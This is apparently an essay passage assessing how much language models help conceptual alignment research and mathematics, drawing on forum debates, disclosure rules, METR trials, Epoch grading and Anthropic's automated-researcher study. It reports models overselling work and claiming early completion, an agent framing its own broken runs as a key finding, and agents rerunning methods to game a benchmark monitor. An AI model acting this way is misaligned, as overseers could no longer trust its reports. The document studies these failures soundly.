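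Game theorists have known this theorem for decades, and the author says the proof follows the same idea as published ones. The author also borrowed many of the definitions. The basic set-up draws on a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole and on public lecture notes, and the condition that keeps a player's preferences consistent over time comes from Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore. The author thinks others had already considered the time-slice equilibria but found them uninteresting.

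Claude Opus 5.5 helped extensively to find, analyse and understand this existing work, and drafted some of the mathematical parts. The author substantially reviewed and rewrote all the mathematics they hadn't originally written, and wrote the prose without AI. They don't say which proofs began as Claude's drafts or what errors they corrected. Their own review is the only check they describe, and they omit the proof of one lemma as "morally obvious". This is a small risk because the theorem is already known and has published proofs to compare against.

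The definition that the author believes to be original is that of a "decision point", a set of possible situations in which a player's choices work together to improve the outcome in only some of those situations. For example, a country might threaten to retaliate against an attack at great cost to itself. Retaliating makes things worse if the attack comes, but being willing to retaliate may prevent the attack.

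The author needed this idea because they were confused about what it means for a player to be coherent. More coherent players should have fewer bad equilibria, since they can coordinate their way out, but no existing definition measured coherence in a way that fit this. An ordinary Nash equilibrium lets a player revise their choices at all times at once, yet the stricter test above, which considers one situation at a time, rules out more equilibria. The author calls the new definition a start, and it describes an alliance between situations but doesn't specify which alliances make sense.

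The earlier post had already introduced the ideas of self-distrust and of an equilibrium between a person's successive selves, as well as the problem of threats that nobody would carry out. So the questions came before the mathematics that Opus 5.5 helped draft. Nothing in the account suggests that Claude supplied the new definition, though Claude may have helped the author see sooner which definitions already existed.

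### Solved problems and new concepts

The same distinction came up in a LessWrong exchange about the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A sceptic had argued that producing original mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence, but that finding improvements in areas suited to algebraic manipulation would be a weak one. A reader later asked whether the sceptic had changed their mind now that AI had solved problems such as 205 and 1051.

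The sceptic answered that it had changed very little, though they hadn't evaluated the results. They reasoned that proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting, so success at the first need not involve the second. They would be surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building further theory on them. Even then, they might decide that some interesting concepts are easier to find than they had thought. This reservation is fair, but it means that no clear result would prove the sceptic wrong.

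Some of the solved problems plainly required no new concept. According to Scientific American, Google's Gemini settled problem 1089 by finding a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose author hadn't realised that it answered the question. Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, is a less clear case. People who had tried it usually began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT solved it in its original terms, and Terence Tao told Nature that the solution implicitly linked numbers and probability. A link between two subjects can be the beginning of a concept, although here a mathematician had to point out its significance.

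By summer 2026, AI was settling larger questions. In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture says that a function built from polynomials must be reversible if it stretches or shrinks volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that his function has a factor of −2 everywhere (the minus sign means it also flips orientation) but sends several inputs to the same output, so it isn't reversible. The function fits in one social media post, so other mathematicians could check it easily. In August, OpenAI published solutions, with Lean versions, to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on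 and failed to solve.

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sixteen months later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). After that, nobody could reasonably doubt that models can help prove important new theorems, whatever they had seen in their own conversations with models.

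A proof of that size may contain concepts that mathematicians will go on to use, and that would be evidence on the sceptic's question. But the hypothesis has had a precise statement since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line, and mathematicians already agreed on the function, the line and what would count as a proof. The October post still lacks a definition of coherence, so there is no statement about coherence to give to a prover.

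## Drafting, explaining and checking arguments

Theorists have to explain their definitions and arguments to other people. Language models write fluently and fast, so one might expect explaining to be the first part of conceptual research they help with. Alignment researchers have argued at length about whether it is, partly because people often work out ideas by writing them down.

### How much of the work is communication

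The most specific estimate comes from an early 2024 thread under *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, which announced a team that would look for ways Anthropic's safety methods could fail. Someone, evidently Demski, complained that Claude was decent at programming but terrible at philosophy, and so sped up AI development more than alignment. A researcher who was apparently Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the alignment organisation Redwood Research, replied that most of the alignment work he cared about was ordinary machine-learning research, so models helped about equally with alignment and AI development.

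He took a different view of conceptual work, using the example of "catching AIs red-handed", the question of what a developer should do after discovering that a model is working against it. He estimated that communication makes up 60–90% of that work, including both writing ideas up so that others can follow them and finding the right way to frame them in conversation. He thought models could in theory be quite useful for communication, but called them "pretty worthless" for the actual thinking.

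A model that did all the communication instantly would make the whole job 2.5 to 10 times faster, according to Amdahl's law, which commenters had used to argue against cyborgism. But a researcher looking for a way to frame an idea may discover that the idea is confused. If some of what Greenblatt counted as communication is really thinking, the possible gain is smaller.

In his posts from 2026, Greenblatt sorted tasks by how easily someone can check the result. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from around 15%. He also expected much better results soon on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks, provided that checking them was easy and took few resources. Nine days later, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he complained that models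 oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on larger and harder tasks, and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

No program can check whether an explanation misstates an argument, so the faults he describes in 2026 should also affect the communication he had hoped models could do. A draft might leave out the weak step, for instance, or present an objection as answered when it is only mentioned. A researcher can still use such a draft if she knows what faults to look for. His organisation has since helped to measure models' thinking directly. Cooper and colleagues, who work at Redwood Research and Anthropic, built their index because people hope to give AIs many tasks for which experience provides no practical feedback.

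### A reusable list of mistakes

Demski passed on the most enthusiastic report of help with explaining. In early 2025 he had spoken to someone who said models made them ten times as productive at communicating technical ideas in alignment. This person chose a cluster of mistakes they had often seen people make about alignment, then wrote by hand a long, careful document that paired each mistake with the right response. One entry might cover people who propose to train a model until it stops giving bad answers, and tell Claude to ask them how they would distinguish a model that has changed from one that has learned to hide.

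The document was highly opinionated and would have seemed rude to anyone who received it, but the person only had to write it once. When an email contained one of the mistakes, they gave Claude the email and the document and asked for a reply. Claude wrote a polite and persuasive one, sometimes after a few corrections. They asked Claude for only a small piece of writing at a time, because the quality fell quickly when it tried to do more. They also liked Claude's jokes for presentation slides.

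All of this is second-hand. Demski called the claim plausible, but he didn't name the person or the version of Claude, and he gave no sample reply or timings. There are still good reasons to think the method could work. The person had already done the thinking and put it in the document, so Claude only had to recognise a familiar mistake and reply tactfully. The person also knew the right answer and could quickly check whether a short reply contained it. Demski later had a similar experience with his own notes, as Claude was much better at using them than at filling gaps.

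How large the gain is depends on how often the same mistakes come up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the document takes 20 hours to write, a reply by hand takes an hour, and a reply with Claude takes six minutes. The person is then worse off until about the 23rd reply. After 100 replies they have spent 30 hours where they would have spent 100, and only after many hundreds does the overall gain approach ten. Even a full tenfold gain on everything that Greenblatt counted as communication would speed up his kind of conceptual work by a factor of

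1 / (1 − p + p/10)

where p is the share of communication. That is about 2.2 when p is 60% and 5.3 when it is 90%.

A writer in the same discussion, apparently the newsletter author Zvi Mowshowitz, said that AI didn't speed up his writing much, although it made his coding more than ten times faster. Someone who writes about each week's news has less use for a stock of prepared answers. The method can also fail when an email raises a new objection that resembles an old mistake. Claude may then correct an error the correspondent didn't make, and someone in a hurry might send the reply without noticing.

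### Wyeth's request for labels

In the second half of 2025, Wyeth asked LessWrong for two filters. One would hide every post whose author had used a model at any stage, and he expected to use it only occasionally, as a check on his own thinking. The other, which he expected to use routinely, would hide posts that contained even one model-written word. He worried that more powerful systems could damage their readers' judgement, and he described finding out only afterwards that a model had done much of the work on a post as "epistemic violence". Others objected to the word "violence" because authors who mislead people this way often don't mean to, and one suggested "pollution" instead.

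The theorists who replied differed widely in how much they used models at the time. One, apparently Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and alignment for many years, routinely had models check his posts for errors and assumed most other people did too. If so, a label for any use of models would cover most posts and be useless as a filter. He supported a label for extensive use, though he expected it to punish honest authors and reward dishonest ones. Another, apparently Wentworth, replied that he used no model at any stage for the vast majority of his posts.

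A third, apparently J Bostock, had recently published a post with a massive error because he had seriously misread a paper. He was sure he would have caught it by pasting the paper and the post into Claude and asking for "any egregious misreadings". He didn't say he had tried this afterwards, so the story is better evidence that authors need such a check than that Claude would have caught the error. Other authors could easily test this on their own retracted posts.

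Someone else, apparently the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, proposed a scale to replace the single label:

| Level | Use of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | The author never uses models for anything |
| 1 | The author uses models elsewhere but not for this post |
| 2 | A model helped, for example by looking things up, but supplied no text or images |
| 3 | A model did light editing or made images |
| 4 | A model wrote substantial parts |
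| 5 | A model wrote most of it under a person's general direction |

The participant who got the dovetailing idea from o3 couldn't place their post on this scale. They wrote all the prose except one paragraph, which GPT-5 drafted. The post's rating would depend mainly on that paragraph, even though it only summarised the rest. The scale has no separate place for o3's idea, which mattered much more.

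Another user wanted a second scale for models as discussion partners. They imagined an author who plans to write about how certain forms of authoritarianism ruined Russia and Iran. The author asks a model for similar countries, gets Greece and Iraq with a plausible story for each, and stretches the hypothesis to fit them. The author may type every word and still publish an argument distorted by the model's suggestions. The user admitted that the example was rather weak, but a researcher could easily stretch a definition of agency in the same way when a model suggests another case that the definition should cover.

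### The case against model-written argument

Tsvi, Demski's partner in the 2025 dialogue, makes the fullest case in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). He argues that readers want access to the thinking behind a text as well as its words. Someone who publishes a claim stakes some reputation on it, and readers can ask her for an example, a definition or the alternatives she rejected. They can also watch her view change over later posts. With a model-written paragraph, they have nobody to ask, because the person who posted it didn't go through the reasoning the words suggest.

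Readers also need to know where claims come from. Tsvi imagines that David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has only one source, though he thought he had two. Model-written text makes a shared source harder to detect because it repeats claims without sources, as if they were generally accepted.

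He argues that anyone who wants to publish such text faces a dilemma. If it contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know whether it is true. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. He adds that writing nearly always gives him new thoughts, which an author who skips the writing would miss. He compares skipping it to generating a video of yourself exercising.

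The middle part of the dilemma is the weakest. An author may have investigated a question thoroughly and still write slowly or obscurely, or in a second language. Tsvi answers that he would rather read someone struggling to express a true idea, because he may be able to work out what they meant. This often works for expert readers but usually not for beginners, and the people emailing Demski's acquaintance were making common mistakes. Tsvi also asks authors to publish the prompt instead of the model's text. Demski's acquaintance had prompted the model with a long list of blunt corrections, and had good reason not to send it.

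One commenter raised a different problem with publishing prompts, which is that a text may come out of a long exchange that no single prompt could reproduce. They also rejected Tsvi's claim that models have no thoughts behind their words. Tsvi replied that models have some of the relevant mental states but lack the deeper ones that create new concepts. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because even if a model has a mind, its text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. Another commenter pointed out that the same would apply to text written by a human ghostwriter.

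How much this matters depends on how far readers can check the text themselves. A commenter imagined two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The other reports interviews with Vietnam veterans about abuses they saw. If a model wrote both, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone can check it, but the interviews would be worthless. A conceptual essay falls between the two, because readers can follow its argument themselves but rely on the author for statements such as "I looked for a counterexample and couldn't find one".

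The commenter was thinking of an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which LessWrong's moderators had selected for promotion. Shlegeris had given Claude Opus 4.1 a detailed outline, an older draft with a different structure, and an earlier article as a sample of his style. After some back and forth, he edited the result substantially. The essay included personal statements, such as that he had spent much of his teens online without supervision and that it had been great for him. Shlegeris then published his original draft, which contained, word for word, the two statements the commenter had singled out. Readers could confirm that the statements were his own only because he had kept the draft and shared it.

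*A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* argues that readers should judge a text by its quality and ignore its origin. It predicts that tools like Janus's Loom will lead to better writing because they give a person more chances to exercise judgement. It also says that readers notice a model's style only when the author has been careless. A commenter on the editor Justis's *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* makes a similar point about confirmation bias, saying that people who think model-written prose is always bad will assume that any good prose they read is human.

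This is a sound criticism of evidence from casual reading, but it doesn't address the objection about trust, which applies to good prose as well. One person replied to the defence that, in their experience, it is easy to believe a model is merely writing down your own thoughts when it isn't. The defence contains no model-written phrases, and its author avoids AI "like poison" when writing.

### LessWrong's rule

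LessWrong's current rule dates from early 2026 and largely follows Tsvi. Text counts as "LLM output" if a model wrote it, even if a person edited it, or if a person wrote it and a model substantially revised it. Authors must put such text in a separate block that names the model. They don't need a block for code, for their own prose that a model lightly edited, or for facts and arguments that a model helped them find but that they put in their own words. A moderator who was asked where light editing ends put the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

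The previous rule asked authors who used AI to help them write to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to verify everything in the post. It also told them to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban. The moderators enforced the rule fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. Under the new rule, software rejects posts by either group if they score too high on a test for model-written text.

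The announcement gives two main reasons. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't confident. A model's edits can also change a text's meaning by adding qualifiers or swapping words, and authors often miss these changes because the prose reads smoothly. For example, changing "any one of the others" to "the others" could turn the definition of a strong natural latent into that of a weak one, but would look like a harmless cut.

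Under the announcement's reasoning, it is enough that somebody other than the author produced the text, so the argument doesn't rely on Tsvi's view of machine minds. One moderator dissented, wanting more caution. He cared less about false uses of "I" than about the implied promise that each statement is worth the reader's time, and he wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that nobody could mistake them for the main text.

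The strongest complaint came from Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of models. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of his past writing, and then edits the result. By his reading of the rule, he would have had to label several popular posts as model output, and he expected readers to take the label as a sign of slop. He proposed letting authors say that they stood by a text as fully as if they had written it.

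Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, was surprised by how often people, including experienced users, are wrong when they say this. But the moderators considered cleaning up a dictated draft a separate case, and were happy with Nanda's posts, all of which had scored 0.0 on their detector. In both Nanda's method and the one Demski's acquaintance used, the person supplies the content before the model writes anything. Nanda says the model helped him substantially, so the detector doesn't measure how much a model helped.

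The rule requires a label only for words that a model supplied, and it does not cover whether a text is true. In the same thread, users argued about a post on solar storms that the site had promoted and whose author had used models in the research. One critic said that an expert in the subject had found the plasma physics mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have liked, but he still thought its main point was fine and that blaming the use of models was mistaken. Another user said they cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about whether it had supplied the words.

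The EA Forum, a related site, at first trusted authors to disclose their use of AI and left readers to decide what to read. In July 2026 it reported two problems with this approach (EA Forum, 2026). Some authors who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added needless disclosures. Others posted text that had taken them little effort and claimed to have edited it substantially. The moderators had been settling cases with Pangram, a commercial detector they found remarkably accurate, and decided to try labelling posts automatically by its score. Wei Dai had apparently predicted much the same behaviour from honest and dishonest authors, although he had also doubted that detectors would solve the problem.

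### Checking a draft instead of writing it

One user in the LessWrong thread distinguished two things people call editing: publishing a model's edited version of a text, and asking a model for suggestions but making any changes by hand. The user had never done the first but did the second all the time. A moderator answered that people who don't ask for suggestions on serious writing are arguably making a mistake, and that the site's new editor lets a model leave comments on a draft for this reason.

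A model that isn't good enough to write a draft can still be useful for checking one. If a model has an independent 1% chance of distorting the author's meaning in each sentence it writes, a 100-sentence draft will be free of distortions only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the author has to read every sentence to find out. As a checker, the same model can miss half the errors and still improve the draft. Its false alarms take the author some time to review, but they introduce errors only if she accepts them.

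The two uses also divide the work differently. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that although many answers are easier to check than to produce, checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. A person who has a model write the essay is left with this checking, whereas a person who writes it herself can have the model check every statement and then look only at the ones it flags. The tendency to oversell that Greenblatt describes should also matter less when the model is checking, since it is judging somebody else's work.

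This kind of check works best when the author can quickly confirm what the model finds. Bostock could have reread the disputed passage and seen within minutes whether he had misread it. An objection to the argument itself takes longer to judge, as it did for Cooper and colleagues' expert raters. Asking for errors also encourages less sycophancy than asking for an opinion, though a sycophantic model may invent errors to report.

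It is less clear what an author should conclude when the model finds nothing. One participant in the exchange about labels had models check anything substantial for historical mistakes, and usually didn't verify the answers. Critics said this wasn't fact-checking, because it only added a second unreliable reader. The participant replied that they trusted a model slightly less than a colleague, and that nobody double-checks every conversation with a colleague. Tsvi's essay gives a reason to treat models and colleagues differently. A person asked about crop rotation or seventeenth-century Spain will generally admit they don't know, while a model tends to give a vague or outdated summary that sounds satisfying.

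An unreliable model can still help check an argument if it misses different errors from the author. If the author misses one error in five, the model misses half, and their oversights are unrelated, only one error in ten gets past both. Their oversights are more likely to be unrelated if the author has read the sources herself. If she learned the subject from the same model, it may not catch the mistakes she picked up from it. The participant thought that models invent details but get the overall picture of a field right. Someone else in the exchange had relied on models for a research project in February 2025, and realised only after reading further without one that their overall picture had been very misleading.

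## Whether the reports can be trusted

Almost every figure in these accounts is the author's impression of their own work. Wyeth didn't time anything before guessing 0.99, and Demski gave no timings when he reported his acquaintance's claim of a tenfold gain. The best evidence of how wrong such impressions can be comes from programming, where METR has compared people's impressions with measured times.

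### Feeling faster and being faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the trial that Wyeth had pointed to. It involved 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). The developers described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. David Rein, one of the researchers, had doubted that the trial was worth running because he thought the speed-up was obvious.

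The slowdown result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the trial. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

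So METR no longer has a reliable figure for the gain, and surveys can't easily replace it. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reports that technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. METR warned that such answers may not reflect reality, since the developers in its first trial had been wrong by about 40 percentage points.

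The 19% slowdown in METR's trial shouldn't be applied to theorists, because it came from developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. The error in the developers' impressions is more relevant, because a theorist who claims a gain is making the same kind of judgement, usually with less evidence, since a programmer at least knows when the task is done. The developers also said that the quality of their code sometimes differed depending on whether they had used AI. In theory work, quality is most of what matters, and a trial that recorded only hours would miss it.

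A trial of theorists would also need many tasks, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of their number. A theorist who finished two clearly defined tasks a month would have 24 after a year, about a tenth of METR's total. If the times varied as much as the programmers' did, the confidence interval would be about three times as wide as METR's on a logarithmic scale. A measured slowdown of 19% would then be compatible with tasks taking anywhere from a quarter less time to nearly twice as long.

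Researchers can also count discoveries instead of relying on impressions. In an August note, METR (2026) found that AI had sped up some fields more than others, and that the public record of algorithm optimisation didn't yet show an appreciable acceleration. This puzzled METR because in January one team had reported advances on all five optimisation problems it attempted, at trivial cost. Impressive individual results can evidently occur without much visible change in the field as a whole. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable record, and its researchers would disagree about what to include in one.

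### Grading the work itself

Epoch AI's staff tested models more directly, by marking their work as if a colleague had submitted it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks that people at Epoch do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The average slightly understates the models' usefulness, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do.

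The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities.

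Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. No model met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

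Epoch's results support some of the theorists' older complaints, such as that models make ideas more clichéd. They come from current models, and the graders weren't describing their own productivity. But Epoch asked whether a model could do a whole task to its standard, and a model that falls well short of that can still be useful as a sounding board. Most of the tasks are also rather unlike defining what an agent is, although planning a research project is fairly close.

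When a user asks a model to choose between its own definition and the user's, the model's preference for its own output biases the answer towards its version, while sycophancy biases it towards the user's. The user can hide who wrote each definition, but that removes only part of the problem if the model also favours its own style.

### Beating 28 researchers

Anthropic's evidence looks much more favourable to automation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 fix ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in small open models. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score based on three to five public benchmarks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

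28 researchers who had each written a paper on at least one of the faults spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents because the people submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. The scoring made this especially costly. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

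closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of the fractions. Because this multiplies them together, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. Some of the researchers who proposed these ideas might have fixed the problem with a second attempt.

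Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, or about eight points if the standard deviation were three. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people's ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, as does Anthropic.

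Even a fairer contest would not have tested conceptual work, because people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks before the agents started. For sycophancy, someone had to define the fault as caving to a user's stated belief and decide which tests captured it. Cotton-Barratt counts such choices as conceptual research. The choices also affected the outcome, since agents that optimised a single benchmark didn't find methods that worked more generally. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

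The agents also had good ideas to borrow. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Models did much worse when they needed something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. Those agents also had a score to aim at, so a clear measure of success isn't always enough. An alignment theorist trying to define trust between agents often has neither a clear measure of success nor a published method that nearly works.

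There may be no similar test for philosophy. In November 2026, Dagon asked in *Are Frontier Reasoning Models useful on hard-to-verify problems?* whether anyone had devoted serious resources to applying very powerful models to philosophical or social questions. Dagon had found models, mostly Claude, helpful in their own discussions but not groundbreaking. The index by Cooper and colleagues covers only part of the skill.

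### Which way the biases push

People who expect little from models tend to stop using them, which keeps their estimates too low. If a model helps with 30% of a theorist's questions, about a third of users will see it fail on their first three (0.7³ = 34%), and those who then give up will believe that it never helps. Users whose first attempts go well will carry on and discover that it fails most of the time. Pessimistic mistakes therefore last longer than optimistic ones. Wyeth is the clearest case, since he based a low estimate on little use.

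Wentworth was at least as sceptical, but he and Lorell kept trying. In 2025 he wrote that heavy users of language models seemed to be "mostly moving backwards" while he stayed in place. In summer 2026 he reported that models had begun to speed up meaningful parts of their work over the previous four months or so, mainly coding and proofs. He still found Claude's interpretations of results and its suggestions for next steps mostly useless.

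Several people had told Wentworth and Lorell that they were bad at using models. They invited one of these people to watch while a model failed to help them with some code. He concluded that their coding problems were much harder than his own, and that models were probably worse at them. A single session is weak evidence, but few sceptics have let a critic check their account of how models perform.

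Enthusiasts have the opposite problem and tend to report successes. Someone who tries a model on 20 questions and describes the best answer may describe it accurately but still mislead readers about the model. Chen and colleagues' agents did something similar deliberately. Their monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in most of those the agent had simply rerun the same method to try for a lucky score. A theorist who regenerates an answer until it looks right may not notice that they are doing the same thing.

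Selection also affects forum posts, which probably make models look better than they are for a typical user. A machine-checked proof makes a good post, while two weeks of failed prompting usually doesn't, and Lorell might never have mentioned the failed attempts at his theorem if he hadn't succeeded. Trials like METR's second one probably make models look worse than they are for a typical user, because the keenest users stayed away or withheld their best tasks.

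Many of the reports are too pessimistic about current models because they are old. Demski's "garbage" refers mostly to models from before Claude 3. Wyeth's complaints of November 2024 were already a little out of date when he made them, because he thought he couldn't get the newest Claude. A reader can't simply raise every old estimate, because Demski's warnings about convincing false proofs have held up better than his remarks about what models can't do.

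Errors that users miss make their reports too favourable. This problem is worst outside the user's own field, where Demski thinks models help most, but it also affects experts. Pixton (2025), in *Large Language Models in Math*, mentions several mathematicians who posted model-written proofs that had impressed them but turned out to be bogus. He suspects that most people are worse at checking such proofs than they think. In one proof he saw, the model took a whole number n to be even and then wrote "Since n/2 is odd". That is false whenever n is a multiple of four, but it made the problem trivial. Pixton says that a human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, whereas any line of a model's proof may be wrong.

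Users can also credit a model with their own thinking. Pixton, like Demski, often gets more from writing out a difficulty than from the reply. Someone who remembers the conversation as helpful may have gotten as much from writing in a notebook. The model still contributed something if they wouldn't have written out the difficulty without expecting an answer.

These biases don't cancel out neatly, and they make percentages the least reliable part of any account. Comparisons between tasks are safer, because a person's general enthusiasm or dislike affects their judgment of both tasks. For example, Demski says that Claude was good at finding things in his notes and bad at finishing his proofs, and his mood can't easily explain that difference. METR's follow-up gives this some support. One reanalysis of the data estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten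 substantially, compared with 6% overall. The developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI helped with more, though they may have been poor judges of how much it helped.

Changes of mind are also stronger evidence than steady opinions, particularly when the author had something to lose. After Claude solved his problem, Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a reversal is good evidence that the author saw something new, but weaker evidence of how often other people will see it.

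### Pixton's two notes

Pixton avoided several of these problems by writing down his assessment in August 2025 and again a year later. He kept using models on his own research in between, and described failures as well as successes. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) says he now uses models fairly often but doesn't think they speed up his research by more than about 15%.

In 2025 he found language models useful for writing code to test examples, searching the literature and formatting, all of which he could check quickly. One search began with his suspicion that any finite connected graph should have a natural vector space whose dimension equals the number of its spanning trees (the ways to connect all its points without forming a loop). Keywords were little help, but a model suggested several papers. Even a careful author can remember the same success a little differently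 after a year. In his first note he wrote that the papers included "exactly what I wanted", and in his second that the search had got him "very close to what I wanted".

By 2026 models had also become good at what Pixton calls sanity checks. He describes a statement he doesn't fully understand, and the model looks for a flaw, an easy counterexample or a standard proof. Serious answers can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask just before a break. A flaw is usually quick to confirm. If the model's answer is that the statement is true for deep reasons, he has to check that answer, which may not be worth the time.

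He still found models poor at explaining papers, and they had rarely solved a hard problem for him. He once asked a model for a proof by a particular method and got one with four main steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed. The other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and he spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument himself. He thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

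Pixton says that some uses of models probably began to improve his understanding of mathematics overall in 2026, though only slightly. That understanding is his main bottleneck, and it depends largely on how long he has spent thinking. His estimate of a 15% speedup is still an impression, but it fits his description of his work. He says that coding and literature searches never took up much of his time, and by Amdahl's law, a model that did its share instantly would need to take over only about 13% of the job to produce that speedup.

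The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, who set out a timeline of changing views in October 2026, estimated a gain of 50%. The two figures are compatible because people divide their time differently, and Pixton expects experiences to vary widely even within mathematics.

The pattern in the alignment accounts therefore also appears outside alignment. Pixton, who has no stake in arguments about AI risk, also gets help with searching, coding and checking, but much less with the central problems. Many of those problems involve trying to "find a nice description" of something, which seems harder for models than proving or disproving a precise statement. Epoch saw a similar divide between defined and open-ended tasks in its own office.

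Alignment theorists find it harder to tell whether a model has misled them. Pixton can try a proposed formula on small examples he has already worked out by hand. A proposed definition of an agent can also be tried on examples, such as a thermostat or an ant colony, but researchers don't agree on whether those are agents.
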